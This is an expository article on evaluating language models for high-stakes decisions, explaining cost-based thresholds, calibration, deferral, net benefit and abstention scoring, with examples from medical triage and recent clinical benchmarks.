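# Evaluating language models on high-stakes decisions: separating factual accuracy from the weighing of outcomes

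## Why accurate facts do not settle a decision

A nurse on a telephone line decides whether to send a caller to hospital before anyone knows whether the caller is having a heart attack. A bank decides whether to block a payment that may or may not be fraud. Large language models now make recommendations for such decisions under uncertainty, and there is good reason to test them first where an error could kill someone or destroy their livelihood. Many tests check only facts, such as whether the model names the right disease or gives the right risk. But a recommendation depends on both how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. A model can estimate the likelihoods correctly and still weigh the outcomes in a way its user would reject.

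### Expected cost and the threshold

The simplest case has one uncertain event and two actions. In emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, the event is that the patient needs emergency care. To act is to send the patient to the emergency department; to hold is to advise something slower, such as an appointment in the next day or two. Two errors are possible. A missed event, or false negative, occurs when the model holds and the event is real. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the model acts and the event is not there. Each has a cost:

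| | Event is real | Event is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | c_FP (false alarm) |
| Hold | c_FN (missed event) | 0 |

The costs in the table measure how much worse an action turns out than the best available action would have in the same circumstances, so a correct referral has a cost of zero even though it uses an ambulance and takes an afternoon. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that problems with rewards instead of costs can be converted to the same table by subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff in that column.

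The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, each weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the event is real, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is not. Acting costs something only if the event is not there, and holding only if it is:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of holding = p × c_FN

Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides turns this into c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs leaves p by itself:

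act when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The quantity on the right is the threshold. At exactly that probability the two actions have the same expected cost, and either will do.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The cost ratio, r, is how many times worse a missed event is than a false alarm, and the threshold is 1/(1 + r). Someone with a cost ratio of 10 would accept up to ten needless trips to hospital to prevent one missed emergency, and should act whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone with a cost ratio of 0.1, for whom a needless trip is ten times worse than a missed emergency, should act only when that probability exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%.

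Whether to refer a patient with a 20% chance of an emergency depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If a needless referral counts as 1 unit of harm, referring has an expected harm of 0.8. Holding has an expected harm of 0.2 if a missed emergency is equally bad, so holding is right. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, holding has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so referring is right. The two options are equal when a missed emergency is four times as bad. The patient, the symptoms and the 20% are the same in every case. Among a thousand such patients, holding all of them would miss about 200 emergencies, while referring all of them would send about 800 people to hospital needlessly. A more accurate estimate of the 20% would not settle which of those outcomes is worse.

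Doctors already adjust how probable a disease must be before they treat it, as two examples in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* show. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so harmful.

### What accuracy hides

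Suppose 1,000 patients contact a triage service and 100 of them have an emergency. One policy misses 50 of the emergencies and refers nobody needlessly. Another catches all 100 but also sends 50 people to hospital needlessly. Both policies get 950 patients right, so both are 95% accurate. If a missed emergency counts as 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the total harm is 50 × 10 = 500 under the first policy and 50 × 1 = 50 under the second.

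Accuracy can even rank the worse policy higher. In this example, a service that refers nobody is 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 callers had no emergency, and a service that refers everybody is 10% accurate. Yet if a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless referral, referring nobody does 1,000 units of harm and referring everybody does 900. The totals are close because a caller about whom the service knows nothing has a 10% chance of an emergency, just above the 9.1% threshold for referral. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so anyone who picks a model by its accuracy is treating the two kinds of error as equally bad, probably without meaning to.

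Evaluators therefore need to measure the quality of a model's estimates separately from the choice of threshold. Discrimination is how well a model ranks riskier cases above safer ones. Evaluators usually summarize it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a chosen threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event occurred gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

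A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. A model can be calibrated without discriminating between cases, or the reverse. In the triage example, a model that answered 10% for every caller would be calibrated but useless for telling callers apart. A model that halved each caller's correct probability would keep the same ranking, and so the same AUROC, but would mislead anyone who applied the threshold formula to its answers. A caller with a 15% risk would be given 7.5%, below the 9.1% threshold, and would stay at home.

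An operating point is the pair of error rates that a particular threshold produces. Of the two policies with 95% accuracy, the cautious referrer misses 50% of emergencies and raises no false alarms in the other 900 cases, while the generous one misses no emergencies and raises false alarms in 50 of the 900, or 5.6%. Lowering a model's threshold catches more emergencies but refers more people needlessly. The AUROC is the area under the curve formed by all the operating points a model can reach. The model's discrimination limits which points are available, and the best choice among them depends on how much harm each kind of error does. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) made this point about medical tests with continuous results, where the cut-off is adjustable and its proper place depends on whether the physician cares about harm to health, financial cost or the information the test yields.

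Two models that rank patients equally well can therefore give opposite advice about the same patient. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the poor triage record of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, to how it trades off false positives against false negatives, and less to weak ranking of patients.

### The argument and its premises

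The right action depends on both how probable the outcomes are and how much each of them matters. For the patient at 20%, the right action changed when only the relative weight of the two errors did. The facts of a case fix the probabilities but leave open how much the outcomes matter. A patient's chart and everything medicine knows may support an estimate of 20%, but they don't determine how many needless trips to hospital are worth one missed heart attack. So a model's factual accuracy, however complete, can't show that its recommendation serves the person who asked. Somebody has to supply the weights. If nobody does, the model will still recommend something, and any consistent threshold it uses corresponds to some set of weights.

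Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion from clinical practice in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*. They warn that a language model's values may diverge from human ones "even if AI models no longer confabulate" (make things up).

Facts help determine how bad an error is. The harm of a missed emergency depends on how often a day's delay does lasting damage, which is an empirical question, and c_FN is a summary of further uncertain outcomes. A model that rates a dangerous delay as harmless has made a factual error, but from the outside the error will look like a strange set of priorities, which makes particular failures harder to diagnose. Facts alone still cannot settle the decision. Even if everyone agrees that delay kills one in fifty patients with a certain condition, and that a needless visit takes six hours and leaves the patient with a bill, people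 can still disagree about how many such visits are worth one death averted.

It is also a little too strong to say that facts fix the probabilities. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) treats a probability as a degree of belief that depends on what the assessor knows, so an event has no single probability. Two clinicians can give different numbers without either being mistaken if only one of them has seen the heart trace. An evaluator can fairly demand that a model give the reference probability, which is the correct probability for the evidence it received.

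### Where the facts do settle the matter

Many recommendations can be judged wrong without asking about the user's values. One example is advising against action when the event is nearly certain. Under the threshold rule, acting is right whenever the cost ratio (the cost of a missed event divided by the cost of a false alarm) exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the event. At 99%, that figure is about 0.01, so only someone who thought a false alarm more than 99 times as bad as a missed event would hold back. In one test case from Yamin and colleagues' training study, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses over two semesters, and the question is whether to offer academic support before the student drops out. The case sets the cost of needless support at 100 and the cost of a missed dropout at 1,000, so the threshold is 9.1%. The study's other cost ratios go as low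 as 0.1, which gives a threshold of 90.9%. If the chance of dropping out is 95%, support is therefore right under every ratio in the study.

A very low probability does not always settle a decision. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, holding is right unless the cost ratio exceeds 999, as it may when the event is a crack in an airliner's wing. How close to certainty the probability must be depends on the stakes, because it has to fall on the same side of every threshold that the people concerned might reasonably set.

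Values also matter little or not at all when one action is at least as good as the other whether or not the event is real. Suppose a pharmacist suspects that a patient is taking a second drug that reacts badly with the prescribed one, and has a substitute that works as well, costs the same and does not react with the second drug. Switching prevents harm if the suspicion is true and does no harm if it is false, so the probability threshold for switching falls to zero and any chance of a reaction justifies it. Someone must still rank the outcomes, but a ranking is a much weaker judgment than a ratio of harms, and few people would dispute this one. Real examples are rarer than they seem. An extra scan that seems harmless, for instance, takes a slot from another patient and may show shadows that lead to a biopsy.

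Accurate facts can still settle a decision when everyone's values favour the same option. Yu and colleagues compare two boys. The first is eight, shorter than 97% of children his age, with very little growth hormone and a mutation in the gene for it. They regard hormone treatment for him as uncontroversial. The other is fourteen, at the tenth percentile for height, with a borderline hormone test and no known cause for being short. Doctors disagree about the cut-off for the diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues attribute at least as much of the controversy to the trade-off. The boy may think a possible two centimetres is worth two years of daily injections, his doctor may weigh the rare side effects against a gain of little or nothing, and the insurer may take a third view.

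The same patient can move from a settled case to an open one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, discuss people who have had a blood clot in a deep vein. Trials found that clots recur very often over the first three months without treatment and that anticoagulants, which prevent clotting, greatly reduce the risk, so any rational patient without a reason against it, such as active bleeding, will take the drugs. Later the risk of recurrence falls and the risk of bleeding begins to compete with it. For this choice they derive a threshold for the risk of recurrence above which treatment is worthwhile:

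threshold = (relative value of harm) × (risk of harm from treatment) / (share of recurrences that treatment prevents)

The relative value is the patient's own: 1 if a bleed is as bad as another clot, 2 if it is twice as bad. With invented figures, a drug that causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of recurrences has a threshold of 2.5% for a patient who weighs the two equally and 5% for a patient who dreads bleeding twice as much. At a recurrence risk of 4% these two should choose differently, on the same facts. In the first months, when the risk is far above both thresholds, they should choose alike. (The threshold applies to the risk of recurrence, and not to the probability of disease, because here a new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm. A calculation that entered it in both places would count it twice.)

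In settled cases, an evaluator can write an answer key and mark the model's recommendation against it. The recommendation needs this check even when the model's facts are correct. For example, patients may all want anticoagulants in the first month, but a model that knows the exact recurrence rate could still advise against them if it weighs bleeding more heavily than any patient would.

### Where the separation comes from

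The idea that choices depend on probabilities and utilities goes back to Bernoulli's work in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s. A utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is, and a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. As Quiggin (2002) describes their procedure in *Expected utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned a utility to every outcome and valued an uncertain prospect by the mean of those utilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended the theory to situations where the probabilities are not given, using the chooser's own degrees of belief instead. He also warned against confusing these utilities with the older notion of utility in situations without risk. The same caution applies to cost ratios. A ratio of 10 describes which risks a person would accept in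 exchange for which others, and does not measure how much anyone suffers.

In medicine, the separation became a working rule in 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of the decision to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. They defined the benefit B as how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm H as how much it hurts a patient who does not. Their threshold probability for treating is 1/(1 + B/H). If treatment raises the utility of a sick patient from 30 to 80 and lowers that of a healthy one from 100 to 95, then B is 50, H is 5 and the threshold is 1 in 11. This is the same formula as for a cost ratio of 10, with B as the cost of a missed event and H as the cost of a false alarm.

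The model makes strong assumptions, including that the patient has either one particular illness or none and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*). It also gives the physician only two options. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a diagnostic test, which replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold the physician should withhold treatment, above the upper one the physician should treat without testing, and between them the test is worth its risks. Both thresholds depend on the benefits and harms of the treatment and on the reliability and risks of the test. So a decision to wait for more information, a form of deferral, depends on values as much as a decision to treat does.

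*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) applied the same ideas to computer programs that give expert advice. In a later version of that survey, Henrion and colleagues describe the method as "divide and conquer", which means replacing one hard judgement about which decision is best with simpler judgements about probabilities and preferences, then combining them by calculation. They criticise the rule-based expert systems of the time for having only an implicit model of preferences or none. A language model that advises a patient without any statement of how bad each outcome would be is in much the same position.

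Critics of expected utility theory point out that people do not choose as it prescribes, and its defenders reply that it was always meant as a standard for choices, not a description of them. Gouvernet and colleagues add that its axioms are hard to satisfy in medicine, where a decision-maker may be unable to rank every possible result, and that people understand probabilities poorly and have difficulty measuring utilities. They also report practitioners' objection that good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones well, so the outcome of a single case is poor evidence about the decision. This objection applies to any test of a model's decisions. These criticisms are reasons not to treat the threshold formula as an exact standard. They do less to weaken the claim that accuracy is not enough, which requires only that the right action vary with what people care about. Rival theories of choice,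 such as those that give weight to regret, also accept that premise.

Yu and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which an AI system's behaviour is congruent with human values. This definition is broad and includes honesty and obedience to human control. Decisions under uncertainty call for a narrower sense, which Yamin and colleagues, in their triage study, call decision-analytic alignment. They define it as agreement between a model's recommendations and explicit objectives for the decision. For a choice between acting and holding off, a model is aligned with a person in this sense if it gives missed events and false alarms the same relative weight as that person does. The patient, the hospital and the insurer each weigh these errors differently, and whose weighting the model should use is a separate dispute.

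## Writing the test: actions, costs, cases and scores

To find out whether a model weighs errors as its user would, an evaluator needs a test that separates the facts from the weight given to each error. Somebody usually mixes the two when writing down the right answer, before any model has seen a case.

### An event that someone could check

The uncertain event should be one that an investigator could confirm without judging what anybody ought to have done, such as "the patient had a heart attack, confirmed by a blood test". "The patient should have gone to hospital" is unsuitable because whoever wrote that label had already compared a probability with a threshold. Suppose two physicians agree that a caller has a 15% chance of a heart attack. One thinks a missed heart attack is ten times as bad as a needless trip, so her threshold is 9% and she labels the case "refer". The other thinks it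 is three times as bad, so his threshold is 25% and he labels the case "do not refer". If an evaluator scores a model against her label, the reported accuracy will depend partly on whether the model weighs the two errors as she does.

The event in the triage examples so far, "needing emergency care", has this fault. The arithmetic is unaffected, but in a real test the evaluator should replace the event with a list of diagnoses fixed in advance. Drawing up the list also takes judgement, but the evaluator does it once and openly, rather than separately for each patient.

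A majority vote among experts does not remove the problem, because the vote reflects the majority's threshold. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preferred, Not Safer* that clinicians can disagree because they make different assumptions about risk and acceptable uncertainty, as well as because of mistakes. Expert judgement is more useful for setting costs. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, which uses a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked whether acting on each answer option could plausibly lead to serious harm, and a second radiologist repeated the labelling without seeing the first one's marks. These harm labels were separate from the answer key.

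Even when an event can be checked, the outcome often becomes known only if somebody acted. A hospital finds few of the cancers in patients it did not biopsy, and a bank that lets a fraudulent payment through may learn of the fraud weeks later or never. An evaluator who keeps only cases with known outcomes will tend to keep the suspicious ones, which makes the event look more common than it is.

### Deferral as a third action

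A nurse who cannot decide can bring a doctor to the phone, and a bank can hold a payment while it rings the customer. Deferral means declining to decide and passing the case to a person or a further test, and it needs a cost like any other action. Suppose a missed event costs 10, a false alarm costs 2, and deferring costs 1 however the case turns out. If p is the probability of the event:

expected cost of holding = 10 × p

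expected cost of acting = 2 × (1 − p)

expected cost of deferring = 1

Deferring has a lower expected cost than holding when 10p is more than 1, so when p is above 10%. It has a lower expected cost than acting when 2 × (1 − p) is more than 1, so when p is below 50%. The model should therefore hold below 10%, defer between 10% and 50%, and act above 50%. Without the option to defer, it would switch from holding to acting at 2/12, or about 17%. For a caller with p = 20%, the expected cost is 2 for holding, 1.6 for acting and 1 for deferring.

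In general, the lower threshold is the cost of deferring divided by the cost of a missed event, and the upper one is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of deferring to the cost of a false alarm. The band between them narrows as the cost of deferring rises. With these costs, it disappears when deferring costs 1.67, which is the expected cost of both holding and acting at the 17% threshold. If deferring costs more than that, the model should never ask for a second opinion.

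The calculation assumes that a delay is equally bad for everyone, but in an emergency it is usually worse for people who are ill. If deferring costs 3 when the event is real and 1 when it is not, its expected cost is 1 + 2p, and the band where deferring is best shrinks to between 12.5% and 25%. The cost of deferring also has to cover later mistakes by the doctor or errors in the further test. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for diagnostic tests depend on the test's reliability for the same reason.

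An evaluator who leaves out the cost of deferral has still set one. If the score charges nothing for it, a model can avoid every error by passing every case to a person. If the score counts it as a wrong answer, a model that maximizes its score will never defer. The evaluator should also offer deferral by name, because models seldom choose it unprompted. Elhassan and colleagues studied answers that clinicians had rated on MOOVE, an online platform for judging medical models. Clinicians found serious inaccuracies in 24% of the ratings for shorter cases and 39% for longer ones, yet the share of answers that escalated the case to someone else barely moved, from 1.1% to 1.4%. (The study detected escalation with text-matching rules, which may have missed some of it.)

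### Four sources of cases

Patient records have the details, gaps and irrelevancies that a deployed model will have to handle, and the event in question occurs in them as often as in life. In the NOHARM study of January 2026, researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real primary care consultations. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40. These counts are good evidence that models give dangerous advice on real questions, but they don't show whether a model misjudged a risk or judged it correctly and accepted it.

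To make that distinction, an evaluator needs a reference probability for each case. A single patient's record shows only whether the patient had the heart attack, so the evaluator has to estimate the probability from many similar patients, usually with a statistical model. Any error in the statistical model will look like an error by the language model.

Vignettes, which are cases that clinicians write for the test, are easier to control. An author can change the caller's age and keep everything else the same. But the author knows the answer and picks details that point to it, so vignettes tend to be clearer than real cases. They are also short. The median question on MOOVE is 46 words long. The author also decides how common the event is. If half of a set of chest-pain vignettes are heart attacks, a model whose estimates reflect how often heart attacks occur in an ordinary clinic will seem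 to underestimate the risk, although those estimates may be right for the clinic.

A Bayesian network supplies the missing probabilities. It is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. Experts fill in the tables, and the evaluator can then calculate the probability of the event for any set of findings. Suppose 5% of callers have a disease, and a certain symptom occurs in 80% of them and in 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 callers, 40 have both the disease and the symptom and 190 have only the symptom, so a caller with the symptom has a 40 in 230 chance of the disease, or 17%. Suppose there is also a quick test that is positive for 70% of ill callers and 10% of the others, whether or not they have the symptom. For a caller with the symptom, a positive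 result raises the probability to 60% and a negative one lowers it to 7%, so even this small network produces cases at three different probabilities.

Those probabilities are correct only if the experts' tables are. When a model gives a different figure, the error may be in the network. The evaluator can remove this doubt by putting the tables in the prompt, but then the question is mostly arithmetic, and a good answer no longer shows that the model knows any medicine.

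For a fully synthetic case, the evaluator invents the process that generates it, perhaps with a made-up disease and symptoms, so the probability is known exactly and the case cannot have appeared in the model's training data. Such cases are the cleanest way to study how a model turns a probability into a choice, but they don't show whether it can estimate the risk of a real illness, or whether it would weigh a real death as it weighs an invented one. A careful evaluator will therefore use cases with known probabilities to test the model's choices and real records to test its estimates.

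### Spreading the cases over the range of risk

Clear-cut cases reveal almost nothing about a decision-maker's priorities. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveller during a disease outbreak. If the traveller has tested negative on a test that is never wrong, nobody would order a quarantine, whether they cared more about public health or freedom of movement. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh them differently will decide differently, so their choices reveal their priorities.

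The proof concerns a decision-maker that either acts or holds back, and whose costs reduce to one number, c. This is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, and it is also the probability threshold for acting. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/11. For an observer who knows the probability of the event in each case and sees whether the decision-maker acts, c must lie between the highest probability at which it held back and the lowest at which it acted. The observer's estimate can be badly wrong only if no case had a probability just above c, or none had a probability just below it.

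The theorem turns this into a number of cases. Let ε be the error in c that the observer will tolerate, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. Let d describe how densely the cases lie around the threshold, so that a randomly drawn case has a probability of at least d × ε of falling within ε above c, and the same probability of falling within ε below it. Then this many cases are enough:

number of cases = ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

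If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1. Finding c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence then takes ln(40)/0.02, or 185 cases. For a true threshold of 1/11, this would place the cost ratio between about 8 and 13. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, it takes 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce the number of cases needed by more than a constant factor. If every case is certain, d is zero, and no method can reliably recover c from any number of decisions.

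The theorem has conditions that a language model may not meet. The observer must know the correct probability in each case, and the decision-maker must use that probability and always follow one fixed threshold. A model whose answers vary from run to run may act at 8% and decline to act at 12%, and then no threshold fits all its choices. Laidlaw and Russell relax the conditions for a decision-maker who ignores some of the evidence, such as a hurried emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which evidence the doctor ignores, the same formula applies to probabilities based on the remaining evidence. If not, and under a further technical condition, the number of cases needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the tolerated error ε roughly quadruples that number.

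An evaluator can choose the test cases, whereas Laidlaw and Russell's observer must take them as they come. Evenly spaced probabilities are a poor choice when missed events are much worse than false alarms. A person who is indifferent at probability p has a cost ratio of (1 − p)/p, so cases at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 33% and 50% separate people at ratios of about 99, 49, 19, 9, 4, 2 and 1. Cases at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% would not distinguish between people with ratios above 9, even though ratios of 10 and 100 lead to very different advice for a caller at 5%.

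The same method can test whether a model treats people alike. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, such as emergency patients with and without insurance. A difference would mean that the decision-maker weighs the same error differently depending on who suffers it. The test then needs cases near the threshold for each group.

### Net benefit

Once the cases exist, the score has to respect the costs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed one for this purpose in 2006, called net benefit, as part of a method known as decision curve analysis. It counts the events a policy catches and subtracts its false alarms, after converting them into the same unit. With n cases and a threshold t:

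net benefit = (events caught / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a missed event. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy subtracts a quarter of a caught cancer from the score.

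Net benefit distinguishes the two triage policies from the earlier example, which are both 95% accurate on 1,000 callers, 100 of whom have an emergency. At a threshold of 1/11, each false alarm subtracts a tenth of what each emergency caught adds. The cautious policy catches 50 emergencies and refers nobody needlessly, so its net benefit is 50/1,000 = 0.050. The generous policy catches all 100 and refers 50 callers needlessly, so its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.050 × 0.1 = 0.095, equivalent to catching 95 emergencies per 1,000 callers with no false alarms.

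| Policy | Threshold 1/11 | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Generous | 0.095 | 0.050 | −0.100 |
| Refer everybody | 0.010 | −0.800 | −3.500 |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1/2, where both errors are equally bad, the cautious and generous policies tie, as they do on accuracy. At 4/5, where a needless referral is four times as bad as a missed emergency, the generous policy does worse than referring nobody. Net benefit and total cost always rank policies the same way on the same cases, because net benefit equals the share of cases with a real event minus the average cost per case, measured in missed events. For the generous policy, this is 0.100 − 0.005 = 0.095.

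A policy is worth using only if it does better than both referring everybody and referring nobody. A decision curve plots the net benefit of all three over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), on screening for opioid misuse, plots this curve for thresholds from 5% to 50% and also adds up the net benefit over that range. The curve is useful when the evaluator does not yet know whose threshold will apply. The total is less useful because it gives every threshold in the range equal weight, which reintroduces an unstated judgement about costs.

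*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that net benefit is also a proper scoring rule, so a model cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the true one. At any single threshold, though, the incentive to report the true probability is weak, because a wrong probability lowers net benefit only if it falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the true one. For example, a model that answers 60% when the true probability is 95% loses no net benefit at a threshold of 1/11.

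Scores from different case sets are not comparable, because net benefit cannot exceed the share of cases in which the event is real. The formula also has no term for deferral, so a test with three actions should report the average cost. With the costs of 10, 2 and 1 used above, the total cost for 100 callers at a 30% risk would be 300 if the model held them all, 140 if it acted on all and 100 if it deferred on all.

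### Scoring "I don't know"

Tests of factual knowledge pose a simpler version of the same choice. The model can answer or abstain, and the uncertain event is whether its answer is correct. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 5% chance, for example, it gains an average of 0.05 points by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose and tune models by these scores.

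Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability q then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The preprint prints 2 for the target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) This is the threshold rule again, with the penalty as the cost of a wrong answer and 1 as the cost of withholding a right one.

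Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On accuracy, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, and it scores higher when the penalties are stated.

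They also ran four leading models of 2025 on these questions, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed lowered accuracy under ordinary grading but raised the score under every stated penalty.

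This scheme gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors do more harm than others. For example, inventing the capacity of an elevator is worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym. For a high-stakes test, the evaluator needs a separate penalty for each kind of wrong answer.

### Harmful errors behind good averages

Two groups working on clinical models in 2026 found that popular summary scores can hide harmful errors. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, by Elhassan and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, analyses 18,685 comparisons from MOOVE, and *Preferred, Not Safer* extends the analysis to 26,804. Clinicians saw two answers without knowing which models wrote them, chose the better one, and rated each from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or lower meant the answer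 was unsafe or seriously misleading.

Clinicians most preferred OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8% but ranked second from last in preference. Across the twelve models in the results table, preference rank was almost unrelated to harmlessness failure rank (a rank correlation of about 0.06). However, the models did not all face the same cases, and some answered far more of the difficult image questions. Failure rates by specialty ranged from zero in general surgery (on only 41 answers) to 90% in reading heart traces, so differences between models may partly reflect which questions they received.

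Comparisons within a pair avoid this problem, because the same clinician judged both answers to one question. In only 4.0% of pairs did the clinician choose the answer they had rated more harmful. In 46.0%, the chosen answer was rated no better on harmlessness than the rejected one, but this includes every pair in which both answers were equally harmless and the clinician reasonably chose on other grounds. Preference votes still carry limited information about harm, since length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse a vote whenever the rejected answer had the higher rating for harmlessness or accuracy. This is also a choice of weights, and an extreme one, because the smallest difference in either rating then outweighs everything else the clinician liked.

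Wind and colleagues tested average accuracy in the same spirit. They ran 34 models on their 200 radiology questions under six conditions, including no outside help, a single search of a radiology reference site, and an "agentic" search in which a system retrieves and reasons in several steps. The mean results for those three conditions were:

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
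|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm. Dangerous overconfidence means choosing a harmful wrong answer and giving much the same answer when asked repeatedly. Agentic search was more accurate than a single search or no help, but it produced more high-risk errors than the single search and as much dangerous overconfidence as no help.

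When a clinician wrote out evidence that supported the correct answer, accuracy rose to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell to 2.6%, so the two measures can improve together when the change is large enough. No hospital could supply such evidence, because the writer must already know the answer. Adding one distracting sentence to the evidence lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third, to 3.5%.

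Per 100 questions, single search made 9.6 high-risk errors and 14.4 others, while agentic search made 10.3 and 11.6. The difference in high-risk errors is small, at 0.7 points on 200 questions, and could easily change with other questions. Taken at face value, though, these results show how the choice of system depends on how bad each kind of error is. The two systems do equally well if a high-risk error is four times as bad as an ordinary one. Someone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer single search, even though it is less accurate overall.

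## Asking for the model's probability and checking that its choices use it

Even with well-chosen cases, a model's choices alone do not reveal how it weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. Suppose a model refers a caller with chest pain to hospital. If it puts the risk of a heart attack at 20%, the referral implies that it treats missing a heart attack as at least 4 times as bad as referring someone unnecessarily. If it puts the risk at 5%, the ratio must be at least 19, and at 60% a ratio of 0.67 would be enough.

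Testing more cases does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose one model estimates risks accurately and refers callers above 10%, while another doubles every risk and refers callers above 20%. They make the same choice about every caller, although the first has a cost ratio of 9 and the second a ratio of 4. The difference would show only if something changed. For example, if developers corrected the second model's estimates but left its threshold alone, it would start keeping callers with a 15% risk at home. The model may be using a different number from the reference probability, so the evaluator has to ask the model for its own.

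### How to ask

The question asking for the model's probability should be simple. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the patient in one sentence, asks for the probability of the condition, and allows a reply of exactly two lines, one figure for "No" and one for "Yes". The question should not mention costs or treatments, because payoffs may change the probability the model gives. An evaluator might also leave out sample figures. This study's prompt shows 0.50 for both answers as a format example, which could pull uncertain replies towards 0.50.

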